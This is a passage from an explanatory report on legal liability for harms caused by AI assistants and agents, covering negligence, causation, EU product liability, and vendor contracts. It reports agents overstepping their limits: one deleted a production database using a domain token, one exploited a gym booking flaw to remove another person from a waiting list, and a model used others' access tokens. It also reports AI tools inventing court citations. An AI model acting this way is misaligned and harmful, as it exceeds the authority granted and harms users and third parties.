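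Most errors in delegated work cost money and injure nobody, and courts are much less willing to compensate purely financial loss. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that in English law the claimant needs a special relationship with the defendant, in which the defendant took on responsibility towards them. A client has that relationship with an accountant, and a customer may have it with a business whose chatbot they consult. US courts also generally refuse to let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence. The traveller whose rental booking vanished in the PocketOS deletion would probably fail for this reason against all four companies, however careless the companies were. The rental firms could argue that losing their data was damage to property, but the law on that is unsettled.

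An employer is liable for an employee's careless use of AI under the doctrine of vicarious liability, which holds one person responsible for another's wrong. The Taskforce thinks the doctrine cannot cover the AI's own errors, because AI is not a person, but *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that US courts could plausibly extend it to AI agents. English law comes close to the same result in a few relationships where the duty is "non-delegable", meaning that whoever owes it cannot pass it on. A hospital trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in a bought-in diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

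### What counts as careless

A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution that a reasonable person in its position would have taken. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man who looked after it was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept him on board. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

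B < P × L

Suppose a hosting company could delay every deletion by 48 hours for $5,000 a year. Without the delay, there is a 1% chance each year that an agent wrongly deletes data and causes a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000 a year. That is twice the cost of the delay, so the company is careless if it doesn't add the delay.

The calculation assumes that the delay would prevent every such loss. If customers often failed to notice a deletion within 48 hours, and the delay prevented only 40% of losses, it would save $4,000 a year and the company would have no duty to adopt it. Each further precaution must be weighed against the losses that would remain without it. If the delay prevents 80% of losses, the remaining expected loss is $2,000 a year. Paying somebody $6,000 a year to approve deletions might have been worthwhile without the delay, but with it,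 the approvals would cost more than they could save.

L includes losses that fall on other people. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic model of agents that work inside users' accounts, finds that an agent's provider invests too little in safety when platforms and third parties bear part of the harm. Likewise, if the hosting company expected to bear only 30% of the $10,000, spending $5,000 would save it only $3,000, so it would refuse. The threat of a negligence claim for the whole loss corrects this, provided the people harmed can actually sue.

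Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody knows the probability of harm (P) for a new assistant. English judges weigh the same considerations without numbers. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing outside her house. Balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been careless by continuing to play there.

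Judges also look at what others in the industry do. According to an essay in Noema, US developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would demonstrably have prevented the injury. A developer that had done all the standard testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers doubted that the safeguards would hold. This seems a fair prediction, but industry custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug owners did not supply radios. A claimant could similarly argue that a developer should have built in a delay before deletions take effect, even if most developers do not.

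### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Hand's formula applies to one defendant at a time. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when several parties could bear a loss, it should fall on whoever could avoid it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the cheapest precaution, and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one.

In the PocketOS case, Railway has a good claim to be the cheapest avoider. It protected every customer at once by extending its dashboard's undo period to actions taken by programs. PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup elsewhere at little cost, but every other customer would have had to do the same to get the same protection.

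Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for companies that host and deploy the models. This makes sense when the error comes from a tendency that only further training can remove, but less sense when it comes from a missing delay or a password that grants too much access, because the laboratory may know nothing about either.

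A rule that places the whole loss on one party gives the others less reason to be careful. Negligence law handles this problem better, because several defendants can be liable for the same loss and a careless claimant recovers less.

### Objective standards for AI

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes judging AI only by objective standards, which ignore what was in anybody's mind. Otherwise, some claims would fail because software has no intent. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to take reasonable care.

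Ayres and Balkin justify this on the grounds that the law considers a person's state of mind largely to protect liberty, because people who fear punishment for innocent mistakes may stop saying or doing valuable things. A program has no liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear. They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. If a human adviser would have owed a client the highest standard of care, the firm owes that same standard when software gives the advice.

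Negligence already uses an objective standard, so the proposal matters most for claims in which intent is missing. It leaves open whether a court would judge the firm's care in choosing, testing and supervising the assistant, or judge the assistant's own act by what a reasonable person would have done. Under the second test, a careful firm would be liable whenever its assistant did something foolish, which is close to liability without fault. Ayres and Balkin write about holding AI agents to objective standards, but explain this as a duty on the people behind them. When a language model invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, they compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, so they seem to be applying the standard to the firm's conduct.

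### Proving that carelessness caused the loss

A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. This need not be hard when many companies are involved. Each of the four companies in the PocketOS case could probably have prevented the deletion by itself, so a claimant could meet the test against every one of them.

Causation is harder to prove when the alleged carelessness affected how the model behaved. The same instruction can produce different results each time, and nobody can know what the agent would have done with better instructions. The Taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 10 of 100 runs with vague instructions and in 4 of 100 with clear ones. If clear instructions never cause new errors, they would have prevented six of the ten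 deletions, so there is a 60% chance that vagueness caused the disputed one. The claimant would win, because the civil standard of proof is more likely than not. If clear instructions reduced the deletions only to seven, the chance would be 30% and the claim would fail, although the deployer was just as careless.

Such experiments need the original model. Mallesons' *Agentic AI* notes that developers have retired some leading models after only one or two years, which is less time than many lawsuits take. The Taskforce thinks an English court could draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records.

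English law also has exceptions for cases where proof is impossible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and it was scientifically impossible to identify which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Another exception applies when several wrongdoers each contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to AI.

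Claimants' lawyers are less confident. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a response to the consultation draft, warns that a firm would take a very large risk by accepting a case while nobody knows how courts will treat these gaps, so injured people may not find a lawyer. Lior, however, notes that under US law a court can infer fault when a self-driving car goes through a red light, without examining the software. A court might draw the same inference when an agent deletes a live database during a routine test, but not when an agent gives slightly bad advice.

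### Acts that nobody asked for

A careless defendant can escape liability if a later event "breaks the chain of causation", meaning that it legally counts as the real cause. Another person's free decision often breaks the chain. The Taskforce gives the example of a knife manufacturer, who knows that criminals use knives but is not generally liable for a stabbing. A developer or deployer is likewise unlikely to be liable when somebody misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purposes, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the company to be liable.

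The Taskforce thinks that a developer or deployer, or both, would very probably be liable for an AI's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It reaches this view even though an AI that does something nobody asked for resembles a person making a free decision, which can break the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the policy reason. When a criminal breaks the chain, the victim can at least sue the criminal, but when an AI breaks it, there may be nobody left to sue. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had called this a "justice gap".

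Older cases provide a better basis for saying that a defendant caused a loss than the wish to find somebody to pay. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a supervised trip escaped at night while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords allowed the owner's claim to proceed because the guards were there to prevent exactly that sort of escape. Similarly, a deployer who must guard against an agent's unwanted acts cannot easily argue that such an act was an outside event.

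Much then depends on how a court describes the "kind" of act. Hardly anybody would have predicted that a coding agent would use a token for managing web domains to delete a database, but many people could have predicted that an agent might misuse a password it came across. English courts tend to accept the broader description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the boy won. A deployer would probably not escape liability just because its assistant caused a foreseeable kind of harm in an unexpected way.

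Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer is more likely to be liable as its system does more without human input. But the Taskforce's sentence is about the chain of causation, so a claimant would still have to prove a duty and a breach. A&O Shearman also report that the Taskforce expects courts to struggle to hold providers liable at the highest levels of autonomy unless the law develops.

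### The claimant's own fault

When a claimant was partly at fault, English courts reduce the damages by whatever share they think just. The Taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that the route has serious hazards another would avoid. A business might be at fault for ignoring the instructions supplied with a system or failing to step in when errors first appeared. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) adds that courts are less likely to blame people who use AI outside business.

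In England, a claimant's own fault can reduce the damages but cannot defeat the claim. Most US states also divide the loss, but many give nothing to a claimant who bears half or more of the blame, and a few give nothing to a claimant who bears any. If PocketOS sued Railway in negligence, PocketOS's lack of a recent backup elsewhere might reduce its damages in England and defeat its claim in some US states. The barge owner in Hand's case also recovered less for his own barge because nobody had been on board.

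### The gym booking

An Australian incident from 2026 shows how these rules might work when an agent harms a stranger. In April, Andrew Bird, who runs a company that makes AI document tools, asked his assistant to book him into gym classes that were often full. The assistant was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can instruct by text message, running with a Claude model. It reported that it had manipulated the booking system and reserved classes months ahead, against the gym's rules. Bird then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Bird from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to reverse this, but it could not, so he had it write a warning about the flaw.

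Bird is the main source for this account. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, reports that Bird has since deleted his blog post about it. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that some people doubt the story because Bird sells AI products.

Even if the story is true, the person removed from the list would have almost no claim in negligence. They lost a place in a queue, which is neither an injury nor damage to property, and hardly even a financial loss. The gym might have a claim against Bird under its membership terms, but it would be in contract.

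Suppose instead that the queue had been for a hospital scan, and that the delay had injured the patient. The law of Victoria, where Bird lives, directs courts to weigh the probability and seriousness of the harm, the burden of precautions and the social usefulness of the activity, which is Hand's comparison with one addition. Before his first request, Bird had used the agent for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings, so he had little reason to expect it to break into anything. By his second request, it had told him that it had got round the system's rules. A person can move up a queue only if someone else moves down or leaves, so he could easily have foreseen harm to another person. He could have told the agent to respect the rules in one sentence. A court could well find him careless in making the second request but not the first.

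The booking software's supplier would be a better target. Checking that a user owns the reservation they are cancelling is a basic precaution, and it protects against dishonest people as well as agents that overstep. The agent's unprompted action would be unlikely to break the chain of causation, because the check exists to stop unauthorised cancellations. Both Bird and the supplier could be liable to the same patient.

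A claim against Anthropic would again depend on whether foreseeing the behaviour is enough when the developer could not foresee the use. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that any agent software could have done the same and that the best models usually refuse to do so. That remark would be a limited defence for him, because it suggests he knew that other models do not refuse.

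The day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, pointed to its guidance that agents may achieve a goal through loopholes the user did not want. It advised people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to review what they do, particularly where other users could be harmed. Because this warning is public, the next user will find it harder to argue that such an act was unforeseeable.

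### Professionals and the duty to check

Lawyers, doctors, auditors and other professionals must work with the skill and care of a competent member of their profession. The Taskforce thinks this duty covers their use of AI. Professionals are likely to be in breach if they use a tool without investigating whether it suits the task, do not understand its limits, or fail to oversee its output.

Invented court citations are the clearest example. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total for failing to check the cases and, above all, for standing by them after the court had questioned them. He saw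 nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

The fine did not stop the practice. By early November 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions about AI-invented material in his public database. Many involve people without lawyers, so the total does not measure professional negligence. It also leaves out invented material that nobody noticed.

Judges have responded with heavier sanctions. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers and instead publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. In September 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. The English High Court warned in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers who cite fake cases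 risk contempt proceedings and, in the most serious instances, referral to the police.

These sanctions protect the courts and do not compensate the client. A client who wants money has to sue the lawyer and prove that competent work would have led to a better result. Mata could hardly have proved this, because Castel dismissed his injury claim the same day as filed too late, and real citations would probably not have saved it.

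Clients of other professions sometimes recover part of the fee instead. Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 to review an automated system for penalising jobseekers. After the report's publication in 2025, the academic Chris Rudge noticed that it cited works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that a GPT-4o model had been used, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be right, but a client pays for a review partly so that it can rely on the sources without checking them.

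Checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes, so the Hand formula is easy to apply. It is much harder to apply to a diagnosis, or to a summary of 10,000 documents, where checking everything would mean doing the work again. HSF Kramer report that the Taskforce's draft allowed that in such cases courts may sometimes accept a limit to the checking a professional can reasonably do, and at other times decide that the professional should not have used AI at all. Ayres and Balkin expect that users may one day reasonably rely on some models without checking, but in 2024 they thought that day had not come.

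A patient's negligence claim against a doctor fails if the doctor chose a suitable AI tool and relied on it reasonably, even when everyone agrees that the tool was wrong. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that the patient would then seek compensation from the tool's developer or supplier. It advises doctors to record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer.

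### Liability for not using AI

A professional might also be negligent for not using AI. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost. Mills & Reeve list two other examples from the statement: an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud across a very large number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a mass of documents.

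The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers read the draft and thought the radiologist example was too simple. A doctor is not negligent just because they lack the newest equipment. In its view, a tool becomes the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it. English law supports this caution. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what they did. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also withstand logical analysis, so a hospital that refused to buy an effective tool could not defend itself indefinitely by showing that other hospitals had refused too.

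The duty to use a good tool can conflict with the duty to oversee it. If software finds tumours more reliably than radiologists do, a radiologist who overrules it will usually be wrong, while one who always accepts its answer exercises little oversight. Under *Bolam*, either radiologist would need other competent radiologists to testify that they might have done the same.

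## Liability for defective software without proof of fault

A company can take every reasonable precaution and still sell a dangerous product. A person injured by that product cannot recover damages for negligence, but can recover them from the manufacturer under strict product liability by proving that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The claimant does not have to prove that anybody was careless.

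The rule took its modern form in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home workshop tool and hit William Greenman on the forehead. The Supreme Court of California reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the injured people cannot protect themselves. European countries adopted a similar rule under a 1985 directive, a type of EU law that each member state must write into its national law.

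For a long time, these rules covered software doubtfully or not at all, because legislators had physical objects in mind and courts refused to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeal court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia strictly liable for the book's contents after two people relied on it, ate the wrong mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2021 on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. Software resembles both a book and a power tool, and the judges in *Winter* suggested that a program that failed to do its job might count as a product.

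### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes liability without proof of fault and counts software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its preamble lists AI systems as an example of software. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

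Information is still not a product under the directive. The directive plainly covers an agent that deletes a folder, because the agent does harm by running, as a faulty power tool does. An assistant that gives dangerous medical advice is harder to classify. Its vendor would argue that the advice is information, like the horseradish column. The patient could reply that the program composed the advice itself, so the defect is in the software. The patient seems to have the better argument, because the preamble's examples of excluded information are media files, e-books and source code, not medical advice composed for one patient. No court has yet had to decide the question.

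### When the rules start

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive remained in force only for products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

An assistant launched before the new rules apply can still come under them if its vendor substantially modifies it, including through an update. Unless product safety law sets its own test, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the vendor did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger. Replacing the underlying model in 2027 might qualify, though a vendor that had planned for new models in its risk assessment would dispute this.

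Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their own laws, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but Austria's government had still not put a bill to parliament by 4 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027.

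A directive does not by itself give anyone a claim against a private company. Until Austria implements the directive, an injured consumer there would have to rely on the old Austrian statute, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows, or sue the state for the delay.

### Who has to pay

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component. "Manufacturer" covers anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or builds it for their own use. For an AI assistant, the product vendor will normally be the manufacturer, and the model developer will probably count as a component manufacturer.

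A deployer is not liable just for using an assistant, but a bank that puts its own brand on a bought-in assistant is. So is a firm that substantially modifies an assistant and then puts it into service. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Each liable company owes the claimant the full amount and has to recover the other companies' shares from them. None of them can exclude or cap this liability by contract.

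### What counts as defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect, so an assistant is not defective merely because its reports are dull. A court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including carelessly. The preamble gives the example of somebody who loses concentration while operating a machine, and a user who approves an agent's fiftieth request without reading it is similar. Warnings alone do not make a dangerous product safe, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. If a product exists to prevent damage, its failure to do so also counts against it, which could apply to guardrails like those Cursor advertised.

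It is unclear how many errors the public should expect from an assistant. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge applied the old European test to blood transfusions that had infected patients with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus but at first had no way to tell which. The judge held that the blood was defective because the public expected clean blood, and that it did not matter that the risk was unavoidable. A court could reason the same way about a model that occasionally deletes the wrong file. But the public did not know about the infected blood, whereas nearly everyone has heard that AI makes mistakes. A vendor could use this difference in its defence, though it should help more with a wrong sentence in a summary than with an irreversible deletion.

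### Updates and learning

Manufacturers have traditionally escaped liability by proving that the defect arose after the product left their hands. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software the manufacturer controls, which includes software it can still update. The manufacturer is also liable if its failure to supply a security update made the product unsafe, but not if the owner failed to install one.

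In the preamble, the European Union adds that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A vendor therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing, as the clinic in Hamm did, that its system acted autonomously.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard for someone who has seen only a chat window. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile new documents and explain technical material clearly. Logs of what the assistant did are an obvious thing for claimants to request. Reed Smith warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house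 lawyers from disclosure. The directive's disclosure duty binds only the parties to the case, so a claimant who sues only the vendor would need another way to get the cloud host's records.

The court presumes that the product was defective if

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a rule requiring it to keep logs, or
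- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. A claimant who still faces excessive difficulties because the technology is complex only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works internally. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

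This will help claimants in some countries more than in others. A German judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely is much easier. Irish courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, so it may change little there.

### The developer's defences

A company escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market, or that the defect resulted from complying with the law. It also escapes liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was within its control. Member states can remove this last defence, and Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence may be of little use to AI developers, since they often publish their models' faults. For example, Anthropic described in a system card how Claude Opus 4.6 used other people's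 access tokens, so it could hardly argue that this behaviour was undiscoverable.

Model developers have a better defence as component manufacturers, because they are not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from the vendor's instructions to them. The experiments by Qu and colleagues would support this defence, because the same model overstepped far more often in some products than in others.

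A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a company owes, but the injured person's own fault can.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim under the directive. A company cannot claim for its own losses, but an insurer that has paid a person's loss can take over that person's claim. The directive also limits what individuals can claim for.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
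|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data had any professional use |
| Purely financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |

The directive treats property and data differently. If an assistant ruins a laptop that its owner uses for both family and business, the directive covers the laptop but not a spreadsheet on it that mixes household and business accounts. When damage qualifies, the claimant can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost income. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage.

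Suppose a woman in Munich buys an AI assistant launched in January 2027, and it corrupts the family photographs she asks it to sort. Her claim under the EU Product Liability Directive should succeed because she is an individual, the data is private and the program has obviously malfunctioned. She can recover what she pays a specialist to restore the files. If she has a free backup, she probably has no loss to claim for. If nobody can restore the photographs, she may get very little, because the directive leaves compensation for emotional loss to national law, and German law rarely grants it for lost possessions.

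A firm whose agent deletes its business database has no claim, however defective the agent was, because the firm is not a human being and its data is professional. Claims by PocketOS and the rental firms that used its software would have failed for both reasons. A self-employed accountant is a human being, but would still have no claim for the loss of professional data.

A customer who overpays because a chatbot gave them wrong fare information also has no claim under the directive. Jake Moffatt lost money, but he was not injured and lost no property or data. The directive does not cover financial loss by itself, even if the chatbot was defective. He would need a claim in contract or negligence, like the one he won against Air Canada.

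Of the three, only the woman with the photographs succeeds, and her loss may be the smallest in money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes a similar distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Its example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive's ban on contractual exclusions does not prevent this, because it protects only claims under the directive.

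### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, and the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. For systems that were not high-risk, which would include most office assistants, the court would have presumed the link between fault and output only if it considered that link excessively difficult to prove.

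The proposal covered companies as well as individuals, and any loss that national law already compensates. It could therefore have helped a firm whose database was deleted in a way that the Product Liability Directive does not. It would not have created new kinds of recoverable loss, so French law would still generally have compensated purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and German law generally would not have.

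The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments' reluctance and said there had been no prospect of agreement soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, and the Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, replies that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone.

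Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison fits the Product Liability Directive better than the withdrawn proposal, which would still have required proof of fault. Van Sparrentak also wants a new act to cover the testing and development of AI.

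### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which defines a product as goods or electricity. Software inside a car or a medical device can make that object defective, but software that a customer downloads or uses online probably falls outside the Act. The Act covers death, injury and damage to private property worth more than £275, and does not mention data.

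The claim of the woman with the corrupted photographs would therefore probably fail under the 1987 Act if she lived in London. She might do better under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which lets consumers claim against a trader whose digital content damages their device or other digital content, but only if reasonable care would have prevented that kind of damage. In Belfast she might have a strict liability claim, because Northern Ireland also has to implement the EU directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* points out.

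The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, took on a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of software and AI. Parliament would have to legislate before any of its recommendations took effect.

### The United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey's statute, partly because it was not a tangible object. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations.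 The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed this distinction.

The distinction could be hard to apply to delegated work. A missing confirmation step is a design defect on almost any view, but a false statement about a fare could be either a defect or just an expressed idea.

Even if an assistant is a product, US courts generally do not allow product claims in tort for purely financial loss. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a commercial buyer whose product damages only itself must rely on contract law. In the US, unlike in the EU, a company can bring a product claim for damage to its other property. PocketOS could argue that its database was such property, although courts disagree on whether data counts.

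Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A few months earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some claims when professionals use their tools, provided the developers publish details of how the models work and where they fail.

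Neither bill had become law by autumn 2026, when several senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators were mainly concerned about misuse and cyberattacks, so any resulting law might do little for a customer whose file an assistant wrongly deleted.

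### The case for and against strict liability

Steven Shavell set out the main economic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence gives a company a reason to take the precautions a court would demand, but no reason to consider how much of a risky activity to carry on. In the earlier hosting example, a 48-hour delay that prevents 80% of losses still leaves $2,000 of expected loss a year, which a careful company would have to pay under strict liability but not under negligence. Strict liability would therefore lead it to look for precautions that no judge had thought of, and it might stop offering a service that did more harm than good.

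The usual reply is that vendors do not control everything, since the deployer chooses which files and passwords the agent can reach. Making the vendor pay for every accident also gives the deployer less reason to be careful. The directive only partly addresses this. It reduces compensation when the injured person was at fault, but if a careless deployer's customer is harmed, the vendor owes the customer full compensation and has to pursue the deployer under national law. This is hard on vendors, but they can afford to bring such a claim, while the customer often cannot.

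Strict liability should also spare claimants from having to prove what went wrong inside a developer's business, but this advantage is limited in many US states, where someone who alleges a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Showing this comes close to proving negligence. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions probably help claimants more than the absence of a fault requirement does.

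Industry groups object to the cost of the reform. The industry federation BDI complains in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) that the reform tilts a balanced system against manufacturers and invites abusive claims. In *Product liability extended*, the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) also expect more litigation. But without liability, the people who suffer the losses have to bear them. The directive also covers only a narrow list of losses, so the makers of ordinary office assistants have less to fear than these complaints suggest.

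A better objection is that strict liability could keep useful tools off the market. Suppose errors by a firm's clerks cost its clients €100,000 a year, and clients can prove carelessness for €40,000 of that. An assistant would reduce the losses to €60,000, but if courts treated every error as a defect, its vendor would have to pay the full €60,000 and would raise its price to cover that. The firm might keep the clerks because their errors cost it only €40,000, even though the assistant would spare clients €40,000 of harm. The firm would still switch if the assistant saved it more than €20,000 in wages and other costs, which it often would. The objection is stronger for medical tools, because most of the harm they do is injury, which the directive covers in full.

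## How contracts and insurance move the loss

A firm whose AI assistant deletes its data has no strict liability claim in the EU, and a negligence claim for lost money is hard to win. How much the firm recovers usually depends on the contracts it accepted. These contracts often form a chain, like the one from Anthropic through Cursor and PocketOS to the rental firms. At each stage, the seller tries to leave the risk of error with the buyer, who may then try to pass it to an insurer.

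### What vendors put in their terms

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine coding assistants, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Replit. He started from a survey of 90 systems, checked it against industry lists, and kept tools whose terms were public. Two researchers read the documents separately and sorted the clauses into ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

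The vendors generally gave users ownership of the output and made them responsible for ensuring it was correct and lawful. Treude objects that the vendors wrote these terms for assistants under close human supervision. Under the terms, whatever an agent does counts as the user's own use of the product, however many steps it took alone. He adds that the products themselves rarely mention the duty to check the output, so many developers see it only when they open an account.

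Treude finds the pattern in all 14 documents, which cannot be quite right, since one is an acceptable use policy and another is a service level agreement. His sample also leaves out privately negotiated contracts. But the vendors' current terms support his main finding, and some are more explicit about agents than he reports.

The *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set limits, review the agent's actions and "promptly raise any errors" with their bank or payment provider. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who turns on the feature that runs code without confirmation accepts all the risks, including outages and data loss. If PocketOS had turned it on before its similar accident, Cursor would rely on this clause, and Crane would reply that Cursor had advertised guardrails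 against such calls.

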